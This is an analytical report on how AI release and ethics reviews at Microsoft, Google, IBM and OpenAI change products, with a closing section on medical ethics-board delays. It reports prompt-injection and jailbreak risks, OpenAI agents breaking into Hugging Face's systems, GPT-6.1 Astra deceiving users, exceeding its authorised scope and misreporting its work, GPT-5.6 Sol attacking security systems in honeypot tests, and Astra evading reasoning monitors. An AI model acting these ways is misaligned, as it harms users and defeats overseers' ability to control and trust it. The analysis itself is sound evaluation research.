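Microsoft's second, broader review covers generative AI products and features. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software assigns requirements based on the project's risk. Like Meta's automated privacy reviews, the review depends on teams giving complete answers, although Microsoft has added quality checks to the process.

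From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's staff carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The two totals probably overlap, since some generative AI products also need a Sensitive Use review. The company has handled over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and the life sciences.

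### What changed in Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork can send emails or schedule meetings to complete it. It needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on the user's behalf.

The reviewers identified the main risks with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Users might trick Cowork into ignoring its safeguards, outsiders might hide instructions in material it reads, and Cowork might produce harmful content or make mistakes.

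The product team then tested Cowork for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork asks for approval before sending or changing content, unless the user gave permission in the original request. It can access only data the user can already access, and it warns the user when it detects a possible hidden instruction. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

Microsoft describes only the finished product, not the design the team first submitted, so readers cannot tell whether the review led to these safeguards. Microsoft also presents approval steps as a general safeguard for agents, so the Cowork team may have planned one from the start. The company reports that Cowork resisted attacks better in the tests but gives no figures.

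Microsoft released Cowork through its Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In between, the team collected feedback and checked whether the safeguards worked outside the laboratory. Microsoft does not say whether the reviewers asked for the staged release or what the feedback changed.

Copilot Health, which also had a Sensitive Use review, answers health questions and can draw on a user's medical records and data from wearable devices. In this case the product team identified the risks itself, working closely with the Office of Responsible AI. The team worried that Copilot Health would rely on poor sources and answer before it had enough information. Someone asking about a sore calf, for instance, might not mention a recent long-haul flight.

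The team addressed the first problem by using a published framework from the National Academy of Medicine to favour credible sources. Users also see answers written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. Copilot Health addresses the second problem by asking follow-up questions, if the user agrees, such as how long a symptom has lasted. More than 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States, the same kind of people who had taken part in its user research.

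A third example involves MAI-Image-1, an image generator. During testing, its developers noticed that it might draw children when a prompt only implied them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the safety filter stricter to reduce the chance of worrying images, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones. Assessment staff checked the test results at each release checkpoint, but the developers had found the problem themselves.

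| Product and change | Who identified the problem | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Cowork: approval before actions | Sensitive Use reviewers and the AI Red Team | Product team |
| Copilot Cowork: release in stages | Not stated | Product team |
| Copilot Health: credible sources and follow-up questions | Product team, with the Office of Responsible AI | Product team |
| Copilot Health: first users limited to selected US adults | Not stated; the limit matches the team's user research | Product team |
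| MAI-Image-1: stricter filter for images of children | Developers, in their own tests | Developers |

Reviewers are credited with spotting the problem only in the first row, and even there the product team chose the remedy, as far as Microsoft's account shows. The Copilot Health row is harder to interpret because any competent team building a health product would worry about bad sources, but staff from the Office of Responsible AI may have persuaded this team to spend more on the problem.

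### Reviews counted, results not counted

Microsoft's chapters on how it develops, releases and uses AI do not state how many products its reviewers altered, delayed or refused. The summary of its 2025 report lists what the company reviewed, including every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, but not the results. Neither source shows how many of the 450 reviews led to design changes.

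Microsoft does count problems that people report after launch. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Of these, 28% turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 21% involved information disclosure and 13% involved harm from the AI's behaviour. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault, searched more than 90 million security records and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

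One missed fault does not show that the reviews are poor, because reviewers may have caught many others. Microsoft introduced a central tool for review documents in 2024, so it could probably count how many submissions its reviewers approved unchanged, approved with conditions or rejected. It could also record whether a safeguard was already in the team's first submission. Without those figures, readers have only case studies that the company picked, all about products it went on to release.

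### Earlier decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM

Some refusals became public in 2021, when Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* described decisions by internal committees at three companies, based on interviews with the people in charge of AI ethics there.

In September 2020, Google's cloud business considered helping a financial company use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The following month, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project. The system would have learned from past lending, and the committee feared it would repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. The committee also ruled out all other deals involving creditworthiness until the company could resolve the problem.

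Google turned the client down rather than offering a safer design. The client could still have bought a similar system elsewhere, and Reuters does not report what the client did. Google's policy was also a pause, since the committee told the sales team that the company hoped to develop credit products someday.

A more senior Google panel held back new tools that infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently. A cloud committee then began to re-examine a 2015 service that sorted photographs by whether people showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Internal reviewers can therefore reconsider products already on sale, although withdrawing a feature that customers use is harder than holding back a new one.

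Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's review board, made up of about 20 department leaders, refused a client's request for face recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. Six months later, IBM announced that it was giving up its face recognition service, but the published account does not link that decision to the board's refusal.

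The clearest example of a conditional approval comes from Microsoft, whose engineers built software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. The software, later sold as Custom Neural Voice, could help people with impaired speech, but someone could also use it to fake a politician's words. The Sensitive Uses panel debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021 Microsoft released it in full, on condition that staff verify that the person whose voice a customer wants to copy has consented. A team that includes specially trained employees must also approve purchases.

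The software could still imitate voices, but the panel had changed who could use it and whose voices they could copy. Some of the people the software could have helped had to wait a long time for it. The panel probably did not need two years of debate to arrive at a consent check, since consent is an obvious concern with copied voices, but it was reviewing a new kind of product and had few precedents.

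Lawmakers have since taken over some of these judgements. In 2021 the EU proposed an AI Act that would restrict face recognition in public places and make companies vet systems for lending and hiring. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025. To prepare for them, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions about products already on the market, and experts followed up on unclear answers. New projects now have to answer the same questions. The company does not report how many products it had to change.

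The people interviewed in 2021 were senior staff describing decisions that reflected well on their employers. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, doubted that such committees could be truly independent and open, and preferred outside oversight. Staff with less power gave different accounts in interviews of how often companies take the reviewers' advice.

### Late reviews and missing authority

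Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, but they had launch dates to meet and often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. The ethics staff could then suggest only changes that fit in the time left, if any were still feasible. Those who had joined a project at the idea stage reported better experiences, because the team could still act on their suggestions.

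Most of the ethics staff could not order a change, such as collecting a better dataset, and needed the product manager to find the time and money for it. A former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when its concerns would get in the way of a launch. Ethics staff therefore tried to win over influential people on each product team. Their success depended on personal relationships, which the companies' frequent reorganisations disrupted; one intern had three bosses in three months.

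Product teams also worked towards numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness was hard to express as a number. When one interviewee recommended tools for testing whether a model treats groups fairly, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, a question that often had no agreed answer.

Some teams never consulted the ethics staff. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" in his part of the company, which academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. All ten were the researchers' own contacts, so the result is weak evidence about the industry.

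A small minority of interviewees described a system closer to Microsoft's, with a compulsory assessment at the start of a project and committee approval for sensitive uses. They mostly liked it. One called it "checks and balances" that caught problems other staff weren't trained to see.

Ali and colleagues call the general pattern decoupling. They describe the familiar gap between policy and practice, and a second kind in which staff follow the policy but it has little connection to its intended result. For example, every team might complete a fairness assessment on time and then launch the model unchanged.

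The study explains why advice often fails, but it is less useful on what happens when it succeeds. Ali and colleagues report that early suggestions could shape a product's direction, but they describe no product that changed. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, so the account comes mainly from people who gave the advice. A product manager might remember some of the same suggestions as impractical.

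### Which arguments move product teams

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly about changes to products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat interviewed 26 professionals who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses.

The most effective argument was a legal one. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had whole teams working on documentation or on fairness in advertising because of existing or expected legislation.

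Ethics staff also appealed to product quality. They presented a biased or unreliable model as a bad product that would lose customers, and some avoided ethical language altogether. This argument worked best when the problem affected many users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because it made up too small a share of the platform's content to affect the product team's main targets.

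Public crises also gave ethics staff unusual power for a while. During elections or unrest, product teams let them quickly make changes that normally required negotiation. The effects could outlast the crisis, as when one engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content that led to a broader project on such content.

A problem was unlikely to be fixed if it carried no legal risk and the fix was expensive. A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road" if it also hurt the product's results. Interviewees responded by asking for less. One concentrated on fixes that a team could add at the end of development, because recommending new training data would take too long. This is the reverse of anticipatory change, because the reviewers adjust their demands to what they expect the product team to accept.

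Ahlawat and colleagues describe a few concrete changes to products. In one case, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point. After negotiation, the team kept the feature but accepted the more cautious advice for other parts of the system. The review made the product safer, but not in the area that most worried the reviewers.

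In another case, a company hurriedly introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems in the company. A count of design changes would include it on equal terms with a carefully tested safeguard. Elsewhere, reviewers required essential fixes before launch and let teams spread the rest over later releases. That reduces delay, but the later fixes only make the product safer if the team completes them. Two interviewees said their companies had already known about some problems that made the news after a launch but had not made them a priority.

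Formal review did not guarantee influence. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist assigned to a major launch was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Another interviewee helped add a fairness measure to the system that engineers use to compare versions of a product, and found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Engineers could see the measure, so this was decoupling of the second kind.

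Established procedures could still help. Interviewees at companies that required reviews said teams expected them and had to think about possible harms in advance. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked flattering data.

Many of the interviewees also admitted knowing little about how product teams made their final decisions. They may have missed changes a team made quietly after reading their analysis, or promises it dropped. Several lost their jobs in layoffs, before or after the interviews, and could not have followed the products after that.

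### What has improved since 2019

Both interview studies date from when many companies were still building their review procedures. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and compares the older research with the newer.

In the early studies, many developers did not see fairness or transparency as relevant to their work. By 2023 most recognised them as important, including people with no formal responsibility for them. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, so a different choice of interviewees cannot explain the broad shift they described towards taking AI ethics seriously.

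Companies have also turned informal efforts into regular jobs. Before 2023, developers often tested for unfair treatment only after a public complaint or because one colleague cared about it. Later studies describe established testing procedures, specialist staff and assessments that begin while a team is still defining the problem. Documentation has become more routine, and some companies include it in employees' performance targets.

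Other problems have hardly changed. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and launching products. A similar number report that even the people assigned to it lack training. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then chose the ones that made their model look fair. More than 100 studies describe guidance that is too abstract to apply to a particular product. Companies now consult users more often, but usually after settling the main features.

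Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards remain fairly rare, and that many lack clear authority, money or a firm place in the development process. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy regulators without changing its products. Something similar happened in American employment law, where companies responded to vague rules against discrimination by creating procedures that courts then accepted as evidence of good conduct.

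These totals show how often researchers reported a problem, not how many companies have it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews cannot show what review changed because they provide no comparison with unreviewed products. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mostly describe Western companies.

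Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. They are nonetheless critical of the industry, and urge researchers to spend less time listing familiar obstacles and more time testing remedies inside companies. They also note that most of the studies cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify people, and recommend that researchers study the companies building the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

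## What do release reviews at frontier AI labs change?

After a release review, an AI lab may release the same model later, release a changed version, or not release the model. OpenAI's reviews led to all three outcomes in 2026, and the company published test scores for successive models, so outsiders can see some of what changed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind review their models under their own safety frameworks.

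### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI works under two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In the second document, OpenAI defines the harms it means to prevent as severe ones, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sorts the risks into four kinds and grades three of them by what a model can do. The higher grades are:

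| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Lets an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help |
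| Loss of control | Matches an expert on complex, sustained work and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control |

The fourth risk, harmful manipulation such as election interference, has no tiers yet. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will address this risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

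Testers can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools might bring out more. In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it acted as if the model had. This puts safeguards in place before the danger is certain, but some of the restrictions may turn out to be unnecessary.

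OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It can choose to ask outside experts for an opinion. For models sold in the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

OpenAI must publish material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its reasons, within 30 days. The changes also go to the Irish board and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The duty to publish does not cover a decision to release one model against the advisory group's advice, so leaders face more publicity for loosening the rules than for releasing that model.

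### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra but said it would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern. In July, the company's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, whose wording nearly matches Tier 3 in the table.

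OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was replacing, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also gave Astra a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways into both. These results support one another, so they are stronger grounds for such an important rating than a single benchmark score would be. The rating also required OpenAI to do more work before it could sell the model, so the company had little reason to exaggerate.

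The delay affected training as well as the release. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter safety requirements. It restarted the largest on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when the company announced the rating.

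OpenAI changed Astra's training so that it would refuse harmful requests more reliably. On the company's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the share that got through by almost four-fifths.

An 8.5% failure rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and other defences would respond to a run of suspicious requests, but the calculation explains why OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and it extended its monitoring of those users across conversations. Automated monitors also check the model's reasoning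 and actions, and stop work that may be unauthorised.

Access changed as well. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, then to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing code that proves a flaw can be exploited. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for such work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

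These limits also hinder legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A security team fixing a flaw could lose time this way while an attacker using another tool continues.

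The review probably caused only some of these changes. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model, so the rating probably explains the tighter access and some of the extra monitoring. The July incident explains much of the work on training systems, and might have led to it under any rating. The cause of the improvement in refusals is less clear. OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it credits Astra's better alignment to several long-running research projects, so some of that improvement would probably have arrived without a review. The strongest evidence of the review's influence is that OpenAI held back work and added protections before judging the remaining risk low enough for release.

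### What changed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to power ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and to handle harder work with less human help. It called off the release on 28 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and at times misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users.

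A more persistent model may also be more likely to overstep a limit to finish a task. The company had improved the persistence that users wanted and found that the unwanted kind increased too. A Critical rating for capabilities had held up GPT-6 Astra, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. The published tiers don't set a rate of deception or overreach at which the company must hold a model back, so outsiders cannot check the standard behind the decision.

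OpenAI shelved only one model in the GPT-6.1 family, Astra. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and links to the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Sol, so customers who had expected a new Astra in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer, depending on the intended date. The review may not account for all of that delay, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR describes the shelving as a delay rather than a cancellation.

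The effect of the extra weeks has to be inferred, because the main published comparison is between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. According to OpenAI's highlights, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, so its replacement was probably an improvement on it, though the two comparisons may have used different tests. It is also unclear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or set it aside and trained another version, because the company had said only that it would work on making its next models safer.

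The new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra in one respect, as they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. In the new models, the fault may have been mild enough to fall within the company's limit, or OpenAI may have judged that other improvements outweighed it. Publishing results from the same test for all three Astra models would settle which explanation is right.

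The review of GPT-6.2 led to at least one design change that outsiders can identify. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to trick into harmful answers and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem. It also strengthened its protections against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), and the company says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), stricter cyber safeguards may again hold up some legitimate security research.

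The figures suggest that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a worse model from the public and brought alignment back to roughly the September level, but not that it pushed the next model far beyond that level. Keeping alignment steady is still an achievement if models' abilities are growing, since a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

### Other releases

The mix of delay, narrower access, added safeguards and changed training varies with the kind of product under review. In April 2025 OpenAI's review let through a GPT-4o update that made the model over-agreeable, and the company then changed its launch rules. No tier in the table would catch this fault, because the tiers cover abilities that could lead to a disaster, whereas flattery does a little harm to many people. A review built around disasters needs a separate check on ordinary behaviour. The refusal to release GPT-6.1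 Astra over the way it reported its work suggests that OpenAI now gives behaviour more weight.

OpenAI faced a different constraint when it delayed an open-weight model in July 2025. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor how people use it, restrict suspicious accounts or take it back. If Astra's weights were published, only the protections trained into the model would remain, and users could try to train those away. Extra time before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for one the company can still correct afterwards.

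The main effect of Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview was to restrict who could use the model. OpenAI sold Astra widely but held back its advanced cyber abilities. Restricting who can use a model relies less on the model refusing the right requests, but it denies everyone else the harmless uses. Holding back only certain abilities lets more people benefit but relies more on safeguards, and Astra's let through 8.5% of OpenAI's own test requests.

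Limits on access can also come from outside a company. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Someone who judged the effects of internal review only by launch terms would credit the company's reviewers with a limit that officials had requested.

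| Release | Main effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None before release | An over-agreeable model went out; new launch rules followed |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Delay | OpenAI postponed the release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Narrower access | Anthropic restricted the release |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Narrower access | The US government asked for a staged release |
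| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | All four | OpenAI paused some work, trained the model to refuse more, added monitoring and limited advanced cyber use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release stopped | The model missed the company's alignment standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Added safeguards | OpenAI adjusted refusals and tightened cyber protections |

Narrower access is the easiest of these effects to reverse. On 5 November, two months after limiting Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. A limit that gives defenders time to use the model first may still be worthwhile, but it should count as a delay if the same abilities later reach everyone.

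### Is the alignment evidence strong enough?

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test that grew out of the July incident, the company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had misbehaved and added "honeypots", opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Astra never tried this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests.

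A result of zero attempts is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. Zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and Astra handles far more than 100 tasks. The more serious objection is that Astra might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer notes that it is remarkably aware of being evaluated. Other critics add that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of the tests OpenAI has published.

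To address this problem, developers have also monitored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, which may reveal an intention that its final answer hides. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. The model had more control over what its written reasoning contained, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers instructed it to. Test recognition and weaker monitoring make each other worse, because reviewers who can't rely on tests need another way to learn what a model would do elsewhere, and its written reasoning had been one of the best.

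Mowshowitz expects alignment to get harder and alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks GPT-6.2's similar scores mean developers are losing ground. He also expects that monitoring written reasoning is, or soon will be, of little value in the situations where it matters most. He accepts that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, and he credits OpenAI for reporting the bad results plainly.

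OpenAI replies that most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers pushed the model to avoid detection. Overall, it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, and it treats monitoring as a second layer behind training. It accepts that it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on the model's written reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is probably better evidence than the honeypots, since tasks from ordinary work should be harder to recognise as a test.

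The comparison with Sol supports replacing it with Astra, as long as Astra's misbehaviour does not do much more damage. If Astra's average serious violation were more than twice as harmful, users would be worse off even with half as many violations. The Critical rating makes that a real possibility in cybersecurity. Being better than Sol is also a modest standard, because Sol attacked the surrounding systems in more than half of the honeypot tests.

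The best evidence that the tests still work is that GPT-6.1 Astra failed them. OpenAI's staff can evidently notice some ways in which a model becomes more deceptive, and the company is willing to act when they do. This doesn't rule out the case critics fear most, a model that deceives well enough to pass. It is also unclear how hard to monitor a model must become before OpenAI would move it up a tier. Tier 2 for loss of control requires that a model can reliably evade detection, so the decision depends largely on how often a model must do so to count as reliable.

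### Who should decide?

OpenAI writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, appoints the group that interprets the results and leaves the decision to executives who also have to sell the model. Critics can object to this arrangement without thinking the executives dishonest, because executives can sincerely prefer the more optimistic reading of mixed results, and rivals' launches give them a reason to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made part of this case. NPR reports that he joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown and warned that companies do not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. A company's review can hold back its own model but not a competitor's.

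In OpenAI's defence, it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference for software developers, when a new model would have been especially welcome. The staff who ran the tests also knew more about the model than any regulator could have learned in the same time. But the episode is evidence about only one decision by one set of leaders. The rules would also have let them accept the lower standard, and the public would have found it harder to tell without a withdrawn model to ask about.

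The law has narrowed OpenAI's freedom somewhat. California and the European Union require developers to explain how they assess and reduce the most serious risks, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response. These requirements make it easier to hold a company to its own procedure. They help less when the procedure depends on a holistic judgement of the evidence, as OpenAI says its threshold decisions do, because two honest reviewers could follow it and disagree.

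Since October 2026, labs have also placed outside assessors inside their companies. These assessors are in a similar position to the privacy specialists who worked alongside the designers of US-VISIT, except that they do not answer to the team whose model they assess. They could examine a model before its developer sets a release date, including versions that the public never sees. Their influence will depend on what they may publish and on whether leaders have to hear them before deciding. At OpenAI, a useful early task would be to run the same deception and scope tests on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, then publish the scores alongside the changes in training between versions.

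## How long does review take, and does more time give a safer result?

OpenAI's customers waited a few extra weeks for a new Astra model in autumn 2026. Medical researchers often wait months for an ethics board's decision. People have timed those waits, so much of the evidence on the harms and benefits of delay comes from medicine.

### How long ethics boards take

In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) found 52 studies with original data on the time and money IRB review takes or the limits it places on research. They counted these as burdens only if they added nothing to participants' protection. Waiting for approval had delayed some projects, and boards that received identical proposals sometimes asked for different or even conflicting changes. Silberman and Kahn concluded that review does impose a burden, but that the evidence was too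 thin to show how large it is, except that separate reviews by local boards were likely to be burdensome for research at several institutions.

Researchers account for part of the wait. Hunter (2015) reports in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* that applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. Committees held them for 45 of those days and researchers for 32, presumably while they made changes. That time may have been useful if the changes made the studies safer, and wasted if the committees only wanted standard wording that they could have supplied in advance.

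*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that boards took an average of 14 days from submission to approval for a study at 14 American sites. The sites took 45 days to submit after receiving the study documents, and another 30 to start after approval. The boards' own time was about 16% of those three months, so a faster board could have saved two weeks at most. But the sites probably spent some of the 45 days preparing the application, which is also time spent on review.

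Waits can vary for reasons unconnected with risk. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of a single plan for an observational study of brain injury. Approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at a centre in the United Kingdom, with a median of 114 days. Every board read the same plan, so its risks cannot explain a difference of almost 18 months. National laws and local habits might explain it, and some slow boards may have reviewed the plan more carefully, but a study of timing cannot show whether their patients were safer.

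### Did a single board shorten the wait?

The 2017 revision of the Common Rule requires a single IRB for most American research conducted at more than one site. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes the separate local reviews that this requirement was meant to replace as inefficient, duplicative and sometimes contradictory. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites a 2010 editorial in which Jerry Menikoff argued that when many boards review one study, responsibility spreads so thinly that participants may face undue risks. On that view, adding boards can make a study less safe as well as slower.

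It is still unclear whether the rule has shortened approval. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* reports that there is too little data to compare single or central review with local review on quality, satisfaction, resource use or efficiency.

In the European study, the median wait was 98 days where one central approval covered a whole country, and 189 days where other centres still needed extensive local review afterwards. Centres that needed only their own local board waited 50 days, although only ten of them supplied usable figures and the countries differed in other ways. Centralising review therefore seems to save time only if local boards then stop reviewing.

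Sites may be reluctant to stop doing their own reviews. According to *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, the most common worry about a single board is that it will miss local conditions. For example, a hospital might know that many of its patients do not speak the language of the consent form. But nobody has settled exactly what counts as local context, so a site can ask for a lot of extra checking to cover it.

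### Does the delay cost lives?

The science magazine Undark (2024) described a terminally ill cancer patient named Seliger, who hoped to join one of two clinical trials and was frustrated that bureaucratic hurdles could delay such trials. His case shows who can be harmed by a slow review, but not how many people are.

Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to count them in 2011. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks that recruited 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Whitney and Schneider multiplied four numbers to estimate what the slower American recruitment cost:

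| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible American patients per month | 19,633 | 760,000 hospital admissions for heart attack in 1987, of which 31% were eligible, a share measured in 1994–96 |
| Deaths prevented per 100 patients treated | 5.6 | The trial's results |
| Delay | 8 months | How much sooner the trial would have finished if the United States had recruited as many patients a month as Britain |
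| Increase in use of the treatment | 75 percentage points | From 1% of patients at most before the trial to 76% in 1998 |

The result is about 6,600 deaths (they give 6,538, presumably from less rounded figures). They based the calculation on the treatment's eventual level of use because a late result delays its whole spread, so patients keep missing out on it for years.

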